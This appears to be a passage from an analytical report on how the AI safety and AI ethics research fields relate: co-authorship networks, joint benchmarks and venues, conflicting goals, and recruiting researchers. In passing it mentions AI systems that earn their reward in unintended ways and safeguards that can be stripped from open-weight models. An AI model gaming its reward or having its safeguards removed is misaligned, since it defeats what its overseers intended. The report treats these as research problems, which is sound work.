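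Relying on a few people is risky because their departure can cut many others off from each other. In the earlier example of six researchers, Chen and Dina had the only tie between the two groups. If Chen took a job at a company that doesn't publish, the groups would lose contact even though five of the six were still writing papers. If Ben and Emil had also worked together, Chen's departure would matter much less.

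But the experiment doesn't show that safety and ethics are unusually dependent on such people. Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most ties overall, rather than the most ties across the divide. Authors who write more papers have more chances to work on both topics, so removing prolific authors would probably raise homophily even if none of them had made a special effort to connect the fields.

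A second result counts against the claim of unusual fragility. Before any removals, the 5% of authors with the most ties lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and after 200 removals the share was 50.8%. The share fell further in the randomised networks, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired ties. These figures don't support Roytburg and Miller's statement that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in randomised ones.

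These percentages also measure how concentrated the paths are, not how many would remain after a removal. A better test would count the pairs of safety and ethics researchers who would still be connected after each removal. It is also unlikely that 200 leading authors would leave at once, and their former co-authors might form new ties. Still, a funder who wants more dependable links should probably start several new collaborations rather than give another grant to the best-connected professor.

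### Joint benchmarks, venues and methods

Roytburg and Miller make three proposals for bringing AI safety and AI ethics together. Researchers could design benchmarks that test whether a model both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups of people fairly. Conferences could hold joint sessions and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. Each field could also use the other's methods. Interpretability tools could help auditors find the source of a biased decision, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow.

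Exchanging methods looks the most promising, because each side gets something it lacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve affected people in their work, while safety researchers almost never do. They also recommend starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge communities or moral outlooks. Both fields already study unreliable benchmarks, opaque models, malicious use and weak governance, so researchers from each could work together on these problems without first agreeing about extinction risk.

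New venues may achieve less, because most papers from both fields already appear at the general machine learning and language conferences, and people can attend the same conference without meeting. Roytburg and Miller point out that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to unite the fields, tends to put their topics in separate tracks in its calls for papers. Requiring joint papers would by definition increase the number of ties between the two fields, so a better sign of success would be whether the same people later wrote together again voluntarily.

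A joint benchmark would need separate scores for robustness and fairness. If it combined them, a developer could raise a biased model's score by making it harder to attack.

AI safety and AI ethics may be moving closer without any of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of papers in the two fields have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making everyone's prose more similar.

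### Reasons to stay apart

Ethics and safety researchers sometimes want different things from the same research. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mainly want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone responsible when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures. A tool that helps an engineer spot a dangerous goal inside a model may be useless to someone who wants to appeal a loan refusal.

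Their recommendations can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) lets outsiders check it for bias, but also lets criminals remove its safeguards. A joint committee might settle on a compromise that satisfies neither group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that compromising can weaken regulation or let companies look responsible without changing much, and that open confrontation may sometimes do more good.

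A broad definition of AI safety creates a similar problem for funders. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and notes that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under this definition, most ethics research is safety research, so a funder could double its spending on "AI safety" without paying for any more studies of how people might lose control of AI.

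Only 101 of the 2,328 safety papers (4.3%) counted earlier at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Their true share of safety work is probably higher, since specialists on these subjects often publish elsewhere. But although safety research has grown in existing subfields, these topics are not yet common there, which is the best argument for also continuing to fund a committed safety community.

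Growth can also harm that community if newcomers arrive faster than anyone can teach them. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* accepts that rapid growth is a risk and that slower, more careful research would make sense if advanced AI were far off. It argues that the sooner advanced AI is expected, the stronger the case for growing quickly. People who agree about the danger but not about the timing could therefore want quite different funding strategies.

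### Recruiting people without persuading them

Researchers can do useful safety research without fearing extinction. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 70% of those asked wanted society to give safety research more priority, while 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If the people who answered the first question were typical of the sample, at least 32% of researchers (70 + 62 − 100) held both views.

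The 70% figure doesn't measure how many researchers would do safety research themselves, since someone can want society to spend more on it and still prefer to study image compression. ESPAI's examples of safety research were also very broad, so a funder would learn more by asking researchers which projects they would take on and what they would need.

Choosing whom to approach by subfield would be a mistake, even if the differences in Gates's interviews are real. About 70% of the reinforcement learning researchers accepted the argument about unintended goals, compared with 43% of the vision researchers. If a conference had 1,000 reinforcement learning researchers and 3,000 vision researchers, about 700 of the first group and 1,290 of the second would be receptive. The more sceptical subfield would have more potential recruits, and fewer people may have approached them already.

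Who makes the case may matter as much. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' old suspicion of the safety community to their reaction to someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A respected vision researcher presenting a technical problem would arouse less suspicion, and the researchers Gates and Burns surveyed preferred technical introductions by people from their own field. A supervisor's support might help doctoral students who fear ridicule more than another essay on superintelligence would.

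Recruiters could start with problems that people already recognise. A vision researcher might work on detecting when a medical system faces cases it can't handle reliably, and a language researcher on stopping models from producing convincing false information, one of the main worries among ESPAI respondents. Someone in reinforcement learning might study systems that earn their reward in unintended ways. All three could contribute to the safety of more advanced systems without changing their estimates of extinction-level risk.

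Recruiters should still be open about their reasons. A researcher who finds out later that a funder's main concern is extinction may feel misled and warn colleagues away. The funder can explain its concern and judge applicants on whether their project would reduce a danger, without asking them to agree with it about how likely that danger is. MATS's ranking question, by contrast, gives applicants a higher score for agreeing.
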